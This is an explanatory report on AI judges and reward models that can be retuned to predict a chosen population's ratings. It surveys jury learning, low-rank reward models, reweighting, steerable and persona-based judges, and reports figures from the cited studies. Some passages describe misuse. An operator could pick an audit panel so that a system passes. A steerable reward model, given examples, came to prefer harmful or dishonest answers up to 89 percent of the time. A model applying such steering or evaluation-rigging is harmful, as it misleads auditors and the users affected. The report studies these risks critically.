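# Risks of AI evaluators that can be recalibrated to any chosen population

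## What an AI judge is and whose judgment it predicts

An AI judge is a model that scores, labels or ranks outputs in place of human raters. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It might receive a question with two candidate answers and return the better one, or receive a social network comment and return a number for how offensive it is. When the question is factual, someone can check the verdict against the facts. But judges often score qualities such as helpfulness, tone and offensiveness, which have no measure apart from what people think of them, so the verdict is a prediction of whether people would approve. The developer determines which people by choosing whose ratings the judge learns from, often without intending to, and with some newer judges the operator can change that choice at will.

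### Three uses

Developers use judges to evaluate their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a toolbox of tests called Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates a scenario, the model under test responds, and a judge scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Petri is also a major part of how the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

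Platforms use AI judges to filter and rank content. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, AI did about half of all content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta aims to exceed 90 percent by the end of the year, though only for specific content formats, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). The company's in-house model learned from the decisions of human moderators, according to *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (RedUSERS, 2026), so it predicts their judgment. Meta employees have complained that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average, as quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation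 Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That figure counts disagreements with someone's answers as mistakes, but it doesn't show whose answers those are.

Some filters already let the operator change the standard. OpenAI's freely available model *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* classifies text against whatever written safety policy the operator supplies, so the operator adjusts a rule rather than a population.

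AI judges have the longest reach when they are used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe in *Position*, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. The second model is a reward model, a judge whose scores are used to train another model or select its outputs. Judges also help to build artificial training data, as the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes. In both cases, the raters' tastes influence how the trained system behaves towards its users, who never see the scores.

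### Why "what people prefer" has no single answer

Predicting people's judgment is complicated because people disagree. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of 107,620 comments. All five gave the same rating to only 15 percent of them.

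Reducing a five-point scale to a yes or no removes some of the small differences between raters, but they still often disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) numbered the same ratings from 0 to 4 and counted 1 ("slightly toxic") or higher as toxic and 0 as non-toxic. Two raters of the same comment still disagreed 35.9 percent of the time. If a share p of people would call a comment toxic, two people picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. The rate would be 35.9 percent if every comment split its raters roughly 77 to 23.

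That figure does not apply to online comments in general, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled the kinds of comments that had produced disagreement in a pilot study. The figure also depends on the threshold for toxicity, and they used a higher one, "moderately toxic", in their own statistical analysis.

Carelessness alone can't explain why raters disagree, because their ratings vary with their identity, beliefs and experience. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.84 times as high for raters to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. The odds were 1.48 times as high for raters who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not.

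Disagreement can even survive when people see the same things in the items before them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated how a judge perceives two answers (which is more specific, say, or more cautious) from how much weight it gives to each quality. In one case 19 AI judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout answers was better. Yet all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 whose view on the point was stable found the other one more insightful. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern in a small companion study: over 21 cases on which AI judges had disagreed, they agreed on individual qualities 92.8 percent of the time and on the overall winner only 57.6 percent of the time. There is no fact about how much specificity is worth in units of insight, and more careful rating would not produce one. (The separation is not clean. When AI judges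 chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate just 64.2 percent of the time, and that at least is a question with an answer.)

### How majority labels settle the matter

A classifier has to output a label even when people disagree about the right one. Developers usually pay several raters to label each item and train only on the label most of them chose, which discards the minority's ratings. Gordon and colleagues point out that keeping every rating does not solve the problem, because a model that minimises its average error will still learn to predict the largest group's ratings.

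They also found that the "implicit jury" behind the toxicity data, the average mix of people whose ratings a standard classifier learns from, was 74 percent White. That share resulted from who took up the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowd-work site where Kumar and colleagues recruited raters. Nobody had picked it as the right share for deciding what counts as toxic.

The loss is easy to miss because developers tend to grade classifiers against majority labels too. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 by the usual method but 0.73 when raters outside the majority were also counted, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checks on AI judges can also overlook minority views. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, and simulates a larger and a smaller group of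 annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool. This is appropriate for a test of shared opinion, and the paper recommends variants for researchers who want each perspective represented, but they have to realise they need one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that majority voting raised agreement between language models and human coders, but cautions that higher agreement need not mean better labels, since the vote may override defensible minority readings.

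Who is hired to label matters as much as how their votes are combined. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of AI answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each pool was unanimous, which should be the easy ones, the two pools chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Both pools' labels still produced the same ranking of the six AI models behind the answers, because the reversals cancelled in the average. This was partly luck, since Jha estimates that the same shifts would reorder a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. Cancellation also doesn't help when labels are used individually, as in training a reward model. Jha expects the choice of pool to affect reward models too, but tested only judges. All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. So when a developer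 reports that a judge "agrees with humans" some percentage of the time, that percentage depends partly on which humans were hired.

### Twelve seats

An invented example shows how much the mix of raters alone can affect a verdict. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, women rate a certain comment 1.4 on average and men rate it 0.8, and that a mean of 1 or more counts as toxic. This gap is hypothetical, and Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between women and men in how readily they call a comment toxic. Now suppose an operator chooses the raters for a twelve-seat panel, as in jury learning, which predicts how individual raters would respond and combines the predictions into a verdict.

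| Panel | Mean rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 women, 6 men | (6 × 1.4 + 6 × 0.8) / 12 = 1.1 | Toxic |
| 3 women, 9 men | (3 × 1.4 + 9 × 0.8) / 12 = 0.95 | Not toxic |

Neither the women nor the men changed their opinion of the comment, but it comes down in one case and stays up in the other. With four women and eight men, the mean is exactly 1.0, which counts as toxic, so changing who fills one seat can reverse the verdict.

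The mix of a panel decides the outcome only when the groups' ratings fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so it matters most for contested items. If the men had rated the comment 1.1, no allocation of seats could have brought the mean below 1.

Both panels' predictions are correct, given the assumed ratings, because each predicts how a different set of people would judge the comment.

### Target population, target distribution and recalibration

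A judge's *target population* is the people whose judgments its operator wants it to predict. The *panel* is the set of simulated raters, with their weights, that produces the verdict. The *target distribution* lists the groups in the target population and each group's share of the weight. It was half women and half men for the panel that returned 1.1, and a quarter women and three quarters men for the panel that returned 0.95. The figures 1.4 and 0.8 are *group estimates*, which are predictions of how one group would rate the item. The example assumed that these estimates were accurate, but a real judge's estimates may not be. *Fidelity* is how closely a group estimate matches what real members of the group say.

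A *configurable judge* is one whose operator can choose whose judgments it predicts without building a new judge. *Recalibration* means changing a judge so that it predicts a different population's judgments. Cao and colleagues come close to this with present-day models. They kept each judge's assessments of individual qualities and learned new weights for those qualities from a chosen set of labels. Agreement with labels the judges had not yet seen rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48 percent to 71.97 percent. The labels came from existing datasets, some of which reflect human preferences and others AI preferences or benchmark criteria, so the judges were retuned to a standard rather than to a particular population. Retuning them to a named group with the same method would require labels from that group.

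Recalibration changes the population whose judgments an AI judge predicts, whereas statistical calibration concerns how well the judge's confidence matches the judgments of a fixed population. A forecaster is *calibrated* in the statistical sense if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. *From Generation to Judgment* uses the word in a related sense, for training that teaches a model to express its confidence more finely. For a judge of toxicity, statistical calibration would mean that the chosen population considers about 70 percent of the comments given a 70 percent chance of being toxic to be toxic. A judge could be perfectly calibrated for the panel of six women and six men and, after recalibration, perfectly calibrated for the panel of three and nine, yet give opposite verdicts on the same comment.

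Sorensen and colleagues, who want AI systems to serve people with differing values, distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects whichever perspective or group someone directs it towards. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

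A configurable judge serves the steerable kind, even when its panel represents a whole country, because it still combines the panel's ratings into one verdict. For example, the panel of six and six produced a rating of 1.1, which neither group gave.

People who can configure an AI judge can also misuse it. Gordon and colleagues warned that a practitioner could purposely exclude a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist model. There is little direct evidence that anyone has misused a configurable judge, but three kinds of misuse follow readily from how such judges work. An operator could aim a judge at an extremist or very narrow group, so that it rewards or permits what that group approves of. A company could present one group's preferences as general agreement, claiming that "people" favour an output when the panel included only that group. And an organisation whose system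 is being audited could pick a panel that lets the system pass.

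## How a judge is retuned to a chosen population

A panel's verdict depends on how each group would rate the item and on how much weight each group gets. Write s_g for the judge's group estimate for group g, and w_g for that group's share of the weight. The panel score is then

S(w) = Σ w_g s_g

where the sum runs over every group in the panel and the weights sum to 1. For the invented comment that women rate 1.4 and men rate 0.8, an even split gives 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1.

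Changing the weights takes only arithmetic. If an operator moves a share d of the weight from group a to group b, the score changes by d × (s_b − s_a). Moving a quarter of the weight from women to men changes it by 0.25 × (0.8 − 1.4) = −0.15, which is why the comment's score fell from 1.1 to 0.95 and the comment became "not toxic". Estimating each group's score is harder, because the judge has to predict what a group thinks of an item that possibly none of its members have seen. The methods below need very different numbers of labels from a new population to do this.

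### Modelling every rater

Jury learning starts from a labelled dataset that also records which rater gave each label and some characteristics of each rater, such as gender, race and political affiliation. A short survey at the start of the work is enough to collect these characteristics. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, each rater had labelled at least 20 comments.

They used this data to train a model to predict how any rater in the dataset would rate a new comment. The design comes from recommender systems, which predict how much a given customer will like a given film. A film service can usually draw on other customers' ratings of the same film, but a moderation system has to handle comments that nobody has rated yet, so the model relies on the comment's text. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the text into a list of numbers. A second list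 represents the rater's groups, based on data from everyone in them, and a third represents how the individual rater differs from those groups. Another network combines the three lists into a predicted rating from 0 to 4.

The operator then describes who should sit in each of twelve seats. A description can be as simple as "woman" or as specific as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". To judge a comment, the program does the following:

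1. It predicts the rating that every rater in the dataset would give.
2. It fills the twelve seats with randomly drawn raters who match the descriptions, and repeats the draw until it has 100 juries.
3. It averages the twelve predicted ratings in each jury.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

The repetition matters because thousands of raters can match a seat marked "woman", and they disagree with each other, so a single jury's verdict would depend partly on which raters were drawn. The median also limits the damage when the model badly mispredicts a few raters, although it can't help if the model is wrong about most of them in the same direction. The operator also learns how stable the verdict is. For example, 85 of the 100 juries might have found the comment toxic.

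This procedure estimates S(w). The expected average of a randomly drawn jury equals the panel score when s_g is the mean predicted rating of the raters in group g and w_g is that group's share of the twelve seats. The median of 100 such averages will usually be close to that score.

Once the model is trained, the operator can change the population by editing the seats, without new labels or retraining, as long as the dataset contains enough raters from the chosen groups. The seats can also change from one comment to the next. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats stay fixed, while the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black raters if it contains "#blm". The program can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Gordon and colleagues meant this to help a community see how far an outcome depended on the choice of jurors.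 For the invented comment and a jury of six women and six men, the search would return three women and nine men.

A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every rater, was off by an average of 0.90 points when predicting individual ratings. A version of the jury model given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. Less than a third of the improvement came from the group information, and the rest came from each rater's own past labels. An operator who knows a new population's demographic make-up but has no ratings from its members therefore has only the less useful of these two kinds of information for retuning the model.

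### Shared components, personal weights

Jury learning needs a dataset that already contains the target group. Low-rank reward models reduce what a newcomer has to supply, by assuming that people differ mainly in how much they care about a limited set of shared qualities. Person i's reward for answer y to question x is

r_i(x, y) = v_i · R(x, y)

Here R(x, y) is a list of scores, one for each shared component, and v_i is the list of weights person i gives those components. The dot means the model multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

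The model learns the components and each rater's weights from pairs of answers where the rater picked a favourite, so nobody has to name the components in advance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula linking rewards to choices, the probability that person i prefers answer y to answer y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′))). Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 percent chance.

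To add a new person, the operator keeps R fixed and fits only v_i, which takes few labels because v_i is a short list of numbers. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on conversations with 21 language models. They learned the components from 643 people and then predicted the choices of 643 others, who had supplied fewer than four labels each on average. The predictions were right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.0 percent for a single reward model shared by everyone and 50 percent for guessing.

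The advantage of personalising was smaller on another task, where people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. With 50 labels from each of 20 new people, the personalised model was 66.7 percent accurate and the shared model 64.3 percent. When both models had learned from fewer of the original raters' labels, their accuracies were 66.2 and 60.0 percent. The extra data helped the shared model much more than the personalised one, so some of the measured benefit of personalising may be due to comparison with a weak shared model.

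Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the same design at about the same time in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). They mostly tested it on artificial raters that each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Ten ranked pairs from a new rater were enough to predict around 70 percent of that rater's choices. Real people don't follow a fixed rule over 13 features.

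Their mathematical result may be more useful for judging claims about populations. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the target population, each label n pairs. Barreto and colleagues put a limit on how far the model's error on this data can differ from its error across the whole population. When there are many raters, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((within / n + between) / m)

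where "within" is how much the model's error varies from item to item for one person, and "between" is how much its average error varies from person to person. Extra labels per person reduce only the first term. To take an invented case, let both terms equal 1 and let the budget be 1,000 labels. Ten people with 100 labels each give √(1.01 / 10), or about 0.32. A thousand people with one label each give √(2 / 1,000), or about 0.045, which is seven times smaller. More labels from the people already in the pool can't make up for a shortage of people. And the result assumes random sampling, so it offers no reassurance at all about a group that the recruiters left out.

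Both papers fit the model to individuals. Going from individuals to a population takes one more step, which is simple because the rewards are weighted sums. If v_g is the average of the weights v_i of the people in group g, then the group's average reward is v_g · R, and the panel score is

S(w) = Σ w_g (v_g · R) = (Σ w_g v_g) · R

The operator can average the groups' tastes first and then score every answer with that average. Adding a population therefore takes no more computation than adding one person.

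Suppose there are two components, detail and caution. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for caution, and answer B scores 1 and 2. One group gives detail a weight of 0.8 and caution 0.2, so its rewards are 2.6 for A and 1.2 for B. A more cautious group reverses the weights, so its rewards are 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B.

| Cautious group's share | Average reward, A | Average reward, B | Winner by average | Winner by majority vote |
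|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.12 | 1.44 | A | A |
| 60% | 1.88 | 1.56 | A | B |
| 80% | 1.64 | 1.68 | B | B |

When the cautious group makes up 60 percent of the population, a majority prefers B, but A has the higher average reward because the other group's preference is stronger. B has the higher average only once the cautious group reaches about 78 percent. Two operators could therefore agree on the target distribution and every group estimate but still get opposite verdicts, because one averages rewards and the other counts votes.

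### Reweighting a fixed judge

JudgeProfile, published by Cao and colleagues in September 2026, describes a way to keep a capable judge and change only its priorities. The judge compares two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, and reports which answer has more of each. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these 87 findings into a probability that the first answer is better overall. To retune the judge, the operator refits only these weights, using labels that reflect the desired standard.

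(These weights belong to qualities of an answer, while the w_g in the panel score belong to groups of people. An operator could use both, with one set of attribute weights for each group and a set of group weights to combine the results.)

Cao and colleagues applied this to 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. They fitted the weights separately for each dataset on three quarters of the labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement rose by 5.49 points, from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, but RM-Bench, a test for reward models, inflated the gain. Its paired answers differ so clearly in style that the attributes almost reveal the label. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points.

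The method's main advantage is that it needs few labels. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the language model's training on the new labels. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on four judges. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four, by between 1.50 and 5.35 percentage points. When both methods had all the training labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. This is probably because 256 labels are enough to choose 87 weights but too few to work out how a whole language model should change. After reweighting with only 32 labels per dataset, however, two of the four judges agreed with the labels slightly less than they had before.

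This method takes extra computation. Cao and colleagues asked about each of the 87 attributes twice, once with the answers in each order, to catch judges that favour whichever answer comes first. That makes 174 questions for every pair of answers. With only the six most influential attributes for each dataset, though, the four judges still got between 70 and 87 percent of the gain they had with all 87.

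JudgeProfile is only indirect evidence about retuning a judge to a population, because its targets were datasets and not demographic groups. Only nine of the 17 datasets contained human preferences. The preferred answers did differ between datasets. For example, the preferred answer tended to be the wordier one in a dataset called Nectar and the less wordy one in another called PPE Best-of-K. A few hundred labels from conservatives, or from teenagers, would plausibly retune a judge to those groups just as well, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

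Reweighting may also fail in some cases, because it changes how much a quality matters but not whether the judge detects it. If one group reads a comment as an insult and another reads it as a joke, they disagree about what the comment contains. If the judge doesn't detect the insult, giving insults more weight won't make it represent the first group.

### Examples and internal corrections

Some newer methods change the judge's behaviour through its input or its internal state. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to read example preferences before scoring. The operator places several pairs of answers in the model's input, marks the preferred answer in each, and adds the pair to be scored. The operator can then change the judge by changing the examples, without retraining the model.

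On RM-Bench, their model's accuracy rose from 60.5 percent with one example to 70.8 percent with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2 percent on the same test, so their model's advantage was flexibility more than accuracy. Conventional reward models can't use such examples by default, and even general-purpose language models may struggle to. Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of 2024, ten ranked pairs from one of their artificial raters. Both models predicted that rater's other choices no better than chance.

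Hong and colleagues also tested whether the model could follow a mixture of preferences. They reversed the preferred answer in a share of the examples and measured how often the model chose the reversed answer on new pairs about moral dilemmas. Ideally, reversing 30 percent of the examples would reverse 30 percent of the choices. With 64 examples, the two shares differed by 7.6 percentage points on average. Matching the shares is somewhat different from representing a population in which 30 percent of people hold the opposite view. If those people disagreed with the rest about everything, they would lose every majority vote, but the retuned model would choose their answer about 30 percent of the time.

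The model also followed complete reversals of preference. In tests of safety and helpfulness, Hong and colleagues gave it examples in which the more harmful or dishonest answer was preferred, and it then chose such answers up to 89 percent of the time. They presented this to show how far the model could be steered, and nothing in the method limits the direction of steering.

Another approach is to correct the judge's internal state. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) left the judge's parameters unchanged and added a small correction to these numbers at a single layer. A small extra component computes the correction for each item. It was trained on individual human ratings so that the judge would reproduce the whole spread of ratings, not just the average.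 If 60 percent of people give a summary a 4 and 40 percent give it a 2, the judge should report that split instead of the average, 3.2.

They measured the gap between the judge's spread and the human one with a distance that is 0 when the two are identical and about 0.83 when they have nothing in common. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average distance for their main judge from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that adjusted only the judge's output ratings achieved most of that improvement, reaching 0.377 without access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning did slightly better than the correction, at 0.338, but had to train about 88 times as many parameters.

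The corrected judge reproduces the disagreements among the people who annotated these benchmarks. To represent a specific group, an operator would need ratings from its members, with a new set for each quality being judged, because corrections learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others. The operator would also need access to the model's internals, which rules out judges that a company offers only through an online interface.

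*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier, similar method that uses fewer labelled examples (up to 130). The method records the average activity of selected parts of a model while the model processes the examples, then inserts that activity when the model scores new answers. In one model this raised accuracy on RewardBench, another test for reward models, from 72.0 to 77.2 percent. Again, the examples defined a task, not a group of people.

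### Persona prompting

Persona prompting needs no labels from the target population. The operator writes a description, such as "a retired teacher in rural Poland who goes to church every week", and instructs a language model to rate the item as that person would. The operator repeats this for each description the panel needs, averages the ratings within each group to get s_g, and uses these averages to compute the panel score. Retuning the judge to another population means writing new descriptions, which takes minutes.

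All information about the group then comes from the language model's training data. The relevant text may include plenty written by members of the group, or it may be mostly what others have written about them, and the operator generally can't tell which. The accuracy of the ratings therefore has to be tested against evidence from outside the method.

A language model judge differs most from jury learning when the chosen group is poorly documented. Gordon and colleagues built their interface to block any group with too few raters in the dataset and to direct the operator to collect more data. A language model will usually return a rating for any description, even of a group it has almost no information about, and that rating looks the same as any other.

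Gordon and colleagues also decided against modelling each group as one representative voice, which they compared to the personas designers use, because it hides disagreement within the group. An operator can reduce this problem by writing many personas for each group, with different ages, jobs and opinions. But someone then has to decide how varied the group is, and can only guess without data from real members.

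### Choosing the weights

The operator still has to choose how much weight each group gets, whichever method supplies the group estimates. In an ordinary reward model, the mix of raters recruited has already set those weights.

When the target population is the public of a country or region, a standard method from survey research is post-stratification, which weights each group by its known share of the population. If N_g of the population's N people belong to group g, then w_g = N_g / N. Suppose that only a quarter of the raters are women, but women make up 51 percent of the population according to a census. For the invented comment, the raw average is 0.95. The post-stratified score is 0.51 × 1.4 + 0.49 × 0.8, or about 1.11, so the comment now counts as toxic.

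This requires knowing the shares. A census reports how many people are women or over 65, but no register lists everyone who has been harassed online or who belongs to a particular subculture. For populations like these, the operator has to estimate the shares or simply pick them.

Post-stratification also corrects only the balance between groups. It assumes that the raters in each group resemble the people in that group who did not rate anything. Crowdworkers over 65 may differ from most people of that age, and giving them more weight doesn't correct for that. The choice of pool matters too, as Jha's comparison of crowdworkers with experts illustrates.

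Narrower groups make this assumption more plausible, but each contains fewer raters. Gordon and colleagues asked moderators to compose juries using four options for gender, seven for race and four for political affiliation, which makes 112 combinations even without age, education or religion. Small groups can also need very large weights. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population but 2 percent of the raters, each of its raters counts ten times as much as in the raw average, and so does any mistake in the model's prediction for that rater.

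### Any population, on demand

A configurable judge that learns from labels can predict a population's judgments only after somebody has collected labels from members of that population.

If a few hundred labels are enough to reweight a judge for a new group, as they were for new datasets, a company could easily buy them from survey participants. Getting the labels is harder when the group is small, difficult to reach or unwilling to take part. The labels also have to suit the task, since a group's ratings of toxic comments may be of little use in predicting which medical advice its members would find helpful.

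Even large datasets may contain few people who match several traits at once. Among the 11,262 raters in the test data for jury learning, only 54 were Hispanic, male and conservative. Moderators specified some combinations for their juries that the full dataset could not supply, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 percent of the seat descriptions. The groups that an operator most wants to add to a panel, because existing systems neglect them, often have the fewest raters.

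The gains in accuracy are modest. The ten-point improvement on PRISM is among the largest in this literature, yet the model still gets 29 percent of people's choices wrong. Some of that error may be unavoidable because people are not perfectly consistent, but such a model is not a reliable account of what a particular person thinks.

A model can predict a panel's average rating more accurately than individual ratings, because its errors about individuals partly cancel out. Gordon and colleagues tested their model on 550 groups of ten real raters who had rated the same comment. Its error on the groups' average ratings was 0.27 points, less than half its error for individual raters, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier. Errors cancel only if they go in different directions, so averaging over more people won't correct a model that consistently underestimates how offensive a group finds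 certain comments.

Persona prompting comes closest to recalibrating a judge to any population on demand, since the operator can name any group and get a verdict immediately. To find out whether the verdict is right, the operator would have to ask real members of the group, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

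## What configurable judges are good for

Configurable judges let their operators choose a target population deliberately, and naming it lets other people inspect and dispute the choice. Ordinary judges aren't neutral either. They predict some people's judgments better than others', and their operators usually don't know whose.

### Whose opinions reward models already match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured the accidental choice in seven openly available reward models. It used 493 questions from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each model scored every possible answer to each question, and a standard formula turned the scores into percentages, like the share of people choosing each answer in a survey. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

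The match on a question is 1 − D / (N − 1), where N is the number of possible answers, arranged in order on a scale. D is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along that scale to reproduce the group's, so a perfect match is 1. Suppose there are four possible answers, the group splits evenly between the first two, and the model's answers are all the second. Half of the model's answers have to move one step, so D is 0.5 and the match is 1 − 0.5 / 3, or about 0.83.

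All seven models matched some groups better than others, and the order was similar across models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The five teams that developed these models probably did not all intend this pattern.

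Part of the pattern may come from the method, though. If a model's scores for the possible answers barely differ, the formula returns nearly equal percentages, which will best match whichever group is most divided. The match with Southerners would then come from those near-equal scores rather than from a Southern slant in the models. The models are also old now, since Elle ran them in 2024.

More recent reward models still have leanings, some of which come from pretraining, before people rate any answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available language models. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave the highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom",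 although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. When Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of models on identical data, they needed roughly 100,000 labelled comparisons to mitigate the difference. This also counts against configurable judges, because a few hundred labels from a new population may leave much of the underlying model's leaning in place.

A low overall bias score is weak evidence that a reward model is unbiased. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but prefer stereotypes about gender and profession, so the average bias score was near zero. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a current reward model systematically gave the same response a higher score when the prompt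 mentioned a white or male person.

Gordon and colleagues measured how much less accurately a default judge predicts some groups' toxicity ratings. Their standard classifier's predictions differed from Asian raters' ratings by 0.83 points on average and from Black raters' by 1.12. The jury model reduced those errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

### Juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues also studied what people do when they can choose the jury. They recruited 18 content moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, and paid each $40 to complete a survey. Each moderator read sample comments for an imaginary social media platform and then filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The analysis covers only 16 juries because the other two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", while the program took it to mean people who describe themselves that way.

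The moderators gave non-White jurors about nine of the twelve seats, 2.9 times their 26 percent share of the implicit jury behind the training data. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high as in the implicit jury, mainly because the dataset contained so few non-binary raters. They made up at most about 3 percent of the implicit jury.

Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Three decided how much say to give a group partly by whether they expected it to call toxic what other groups found toxic, so they were already choosing jurors partly for the verdict they expected.

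The standard classifier was less accurate for the jurors these moderators chose than for raters in general, with an average error of 1.05 points compared with 0.90. The jury model's error for the chosen jurors was 0.62.

Replacing the standard classifier with the moderators' juries changed an average of 13.6 percent of decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points across moderators. The changes fell mostly on divisive comments. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4 percent of the time when the juries changed the decision, compared with 37.2 percent when the juries didn't. If raters split the same way on every comment within each group, those rates would correspond to splits of about 63 to 37 and 75 to 25.

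This evidence is encouraging but limited. Sixteen moderators, all under 35, composed juries for one task on a hypothetical platform, and no real community said whether it preferred the new verdicts. The comparison changed both the prediction model and the jury, so some decisions might have flipped even with the original mix of raters. Gordon and colleagues hope the method will also help with medical decisions and design, where people weigh trade-offs differently, but they demonstrated it only on toxicity.

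### When opinion splits 51 to 49

Even a well-chosen jury leaves some people dissatisfied if everyone gets the same verdict. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, 51 percent of people prefer one answer to a question and 49 percent prefer the other. A system that always gives the more popular answer dissatisfies 49 percent of people every time. If it instead gives each answer as often as people prefer it, it satisfies people 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02 percent of the time, so everyone is dissatisfied about half the time.

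The system can do better if it knows who is asking. Let z be the probability that a particular person prefers the first answer. Giving everyone the same answer satisfies people with probability at best max(average z, 1 − average z). Choosing the likelier preference for each person satisfies them with probability average of max(z, 1 − z), which is never lower. The gain depends on how firm people's preferences are, as these invented cases show.

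| Preferences | Satisfied by the best single answer | Satisfied by an answer chosen for each person |
|---|---|---|
| 51% always prefer A, 49% always prefer B | 51% | 100% |
| 51% prefer A nine times in ten, 49% prefer B nine times in ten | 50.8% | 90% |
| Everyone prefers A 51% of the time | 51% | 51% |

In the last case people are undecided, so knowing who is asking doesn't help. Barreto and colleagues also show that when everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between people generally needs more training data and offers no benefit.

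An experiment with artificial raters tested whether better predictions lead to better answers. Each question had 40 generated candidate answers. A reward model adapted to a rater with 30 examples picked answers that the rater preferred more often than a shared model did, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

Some evidence also comes from real people. Kumar and colleagues took Perspective, a widely used general toxicity classifier that scores comments from 0 to 1, and adjusted it to each person's tolerance. This made its decisions 86 percent more accurate than using a single threshold for everyone. Participants had disagreed with half of its decisions even at a threshold of 0.9 or higher.

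This argument works only where different people can receive different verdicts, as with a chatbot's answers, a personal filter or the rules of separate communities. A comment on a shared page either stays up or comes down for everyone, so when opinion about it splits 51 to 49, recalibrating the judge changes which side is unhappy with the decision.

### Keeping up with a changing population

People's values also change over time. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had built a successful system, aligned it with the values of the day and put it to wide use. The system would still be reinforcing values that most people would now call repressive. Developers could prevent this by repeatedly collecting preferences and retraining, but they will put it off if it costs too much.

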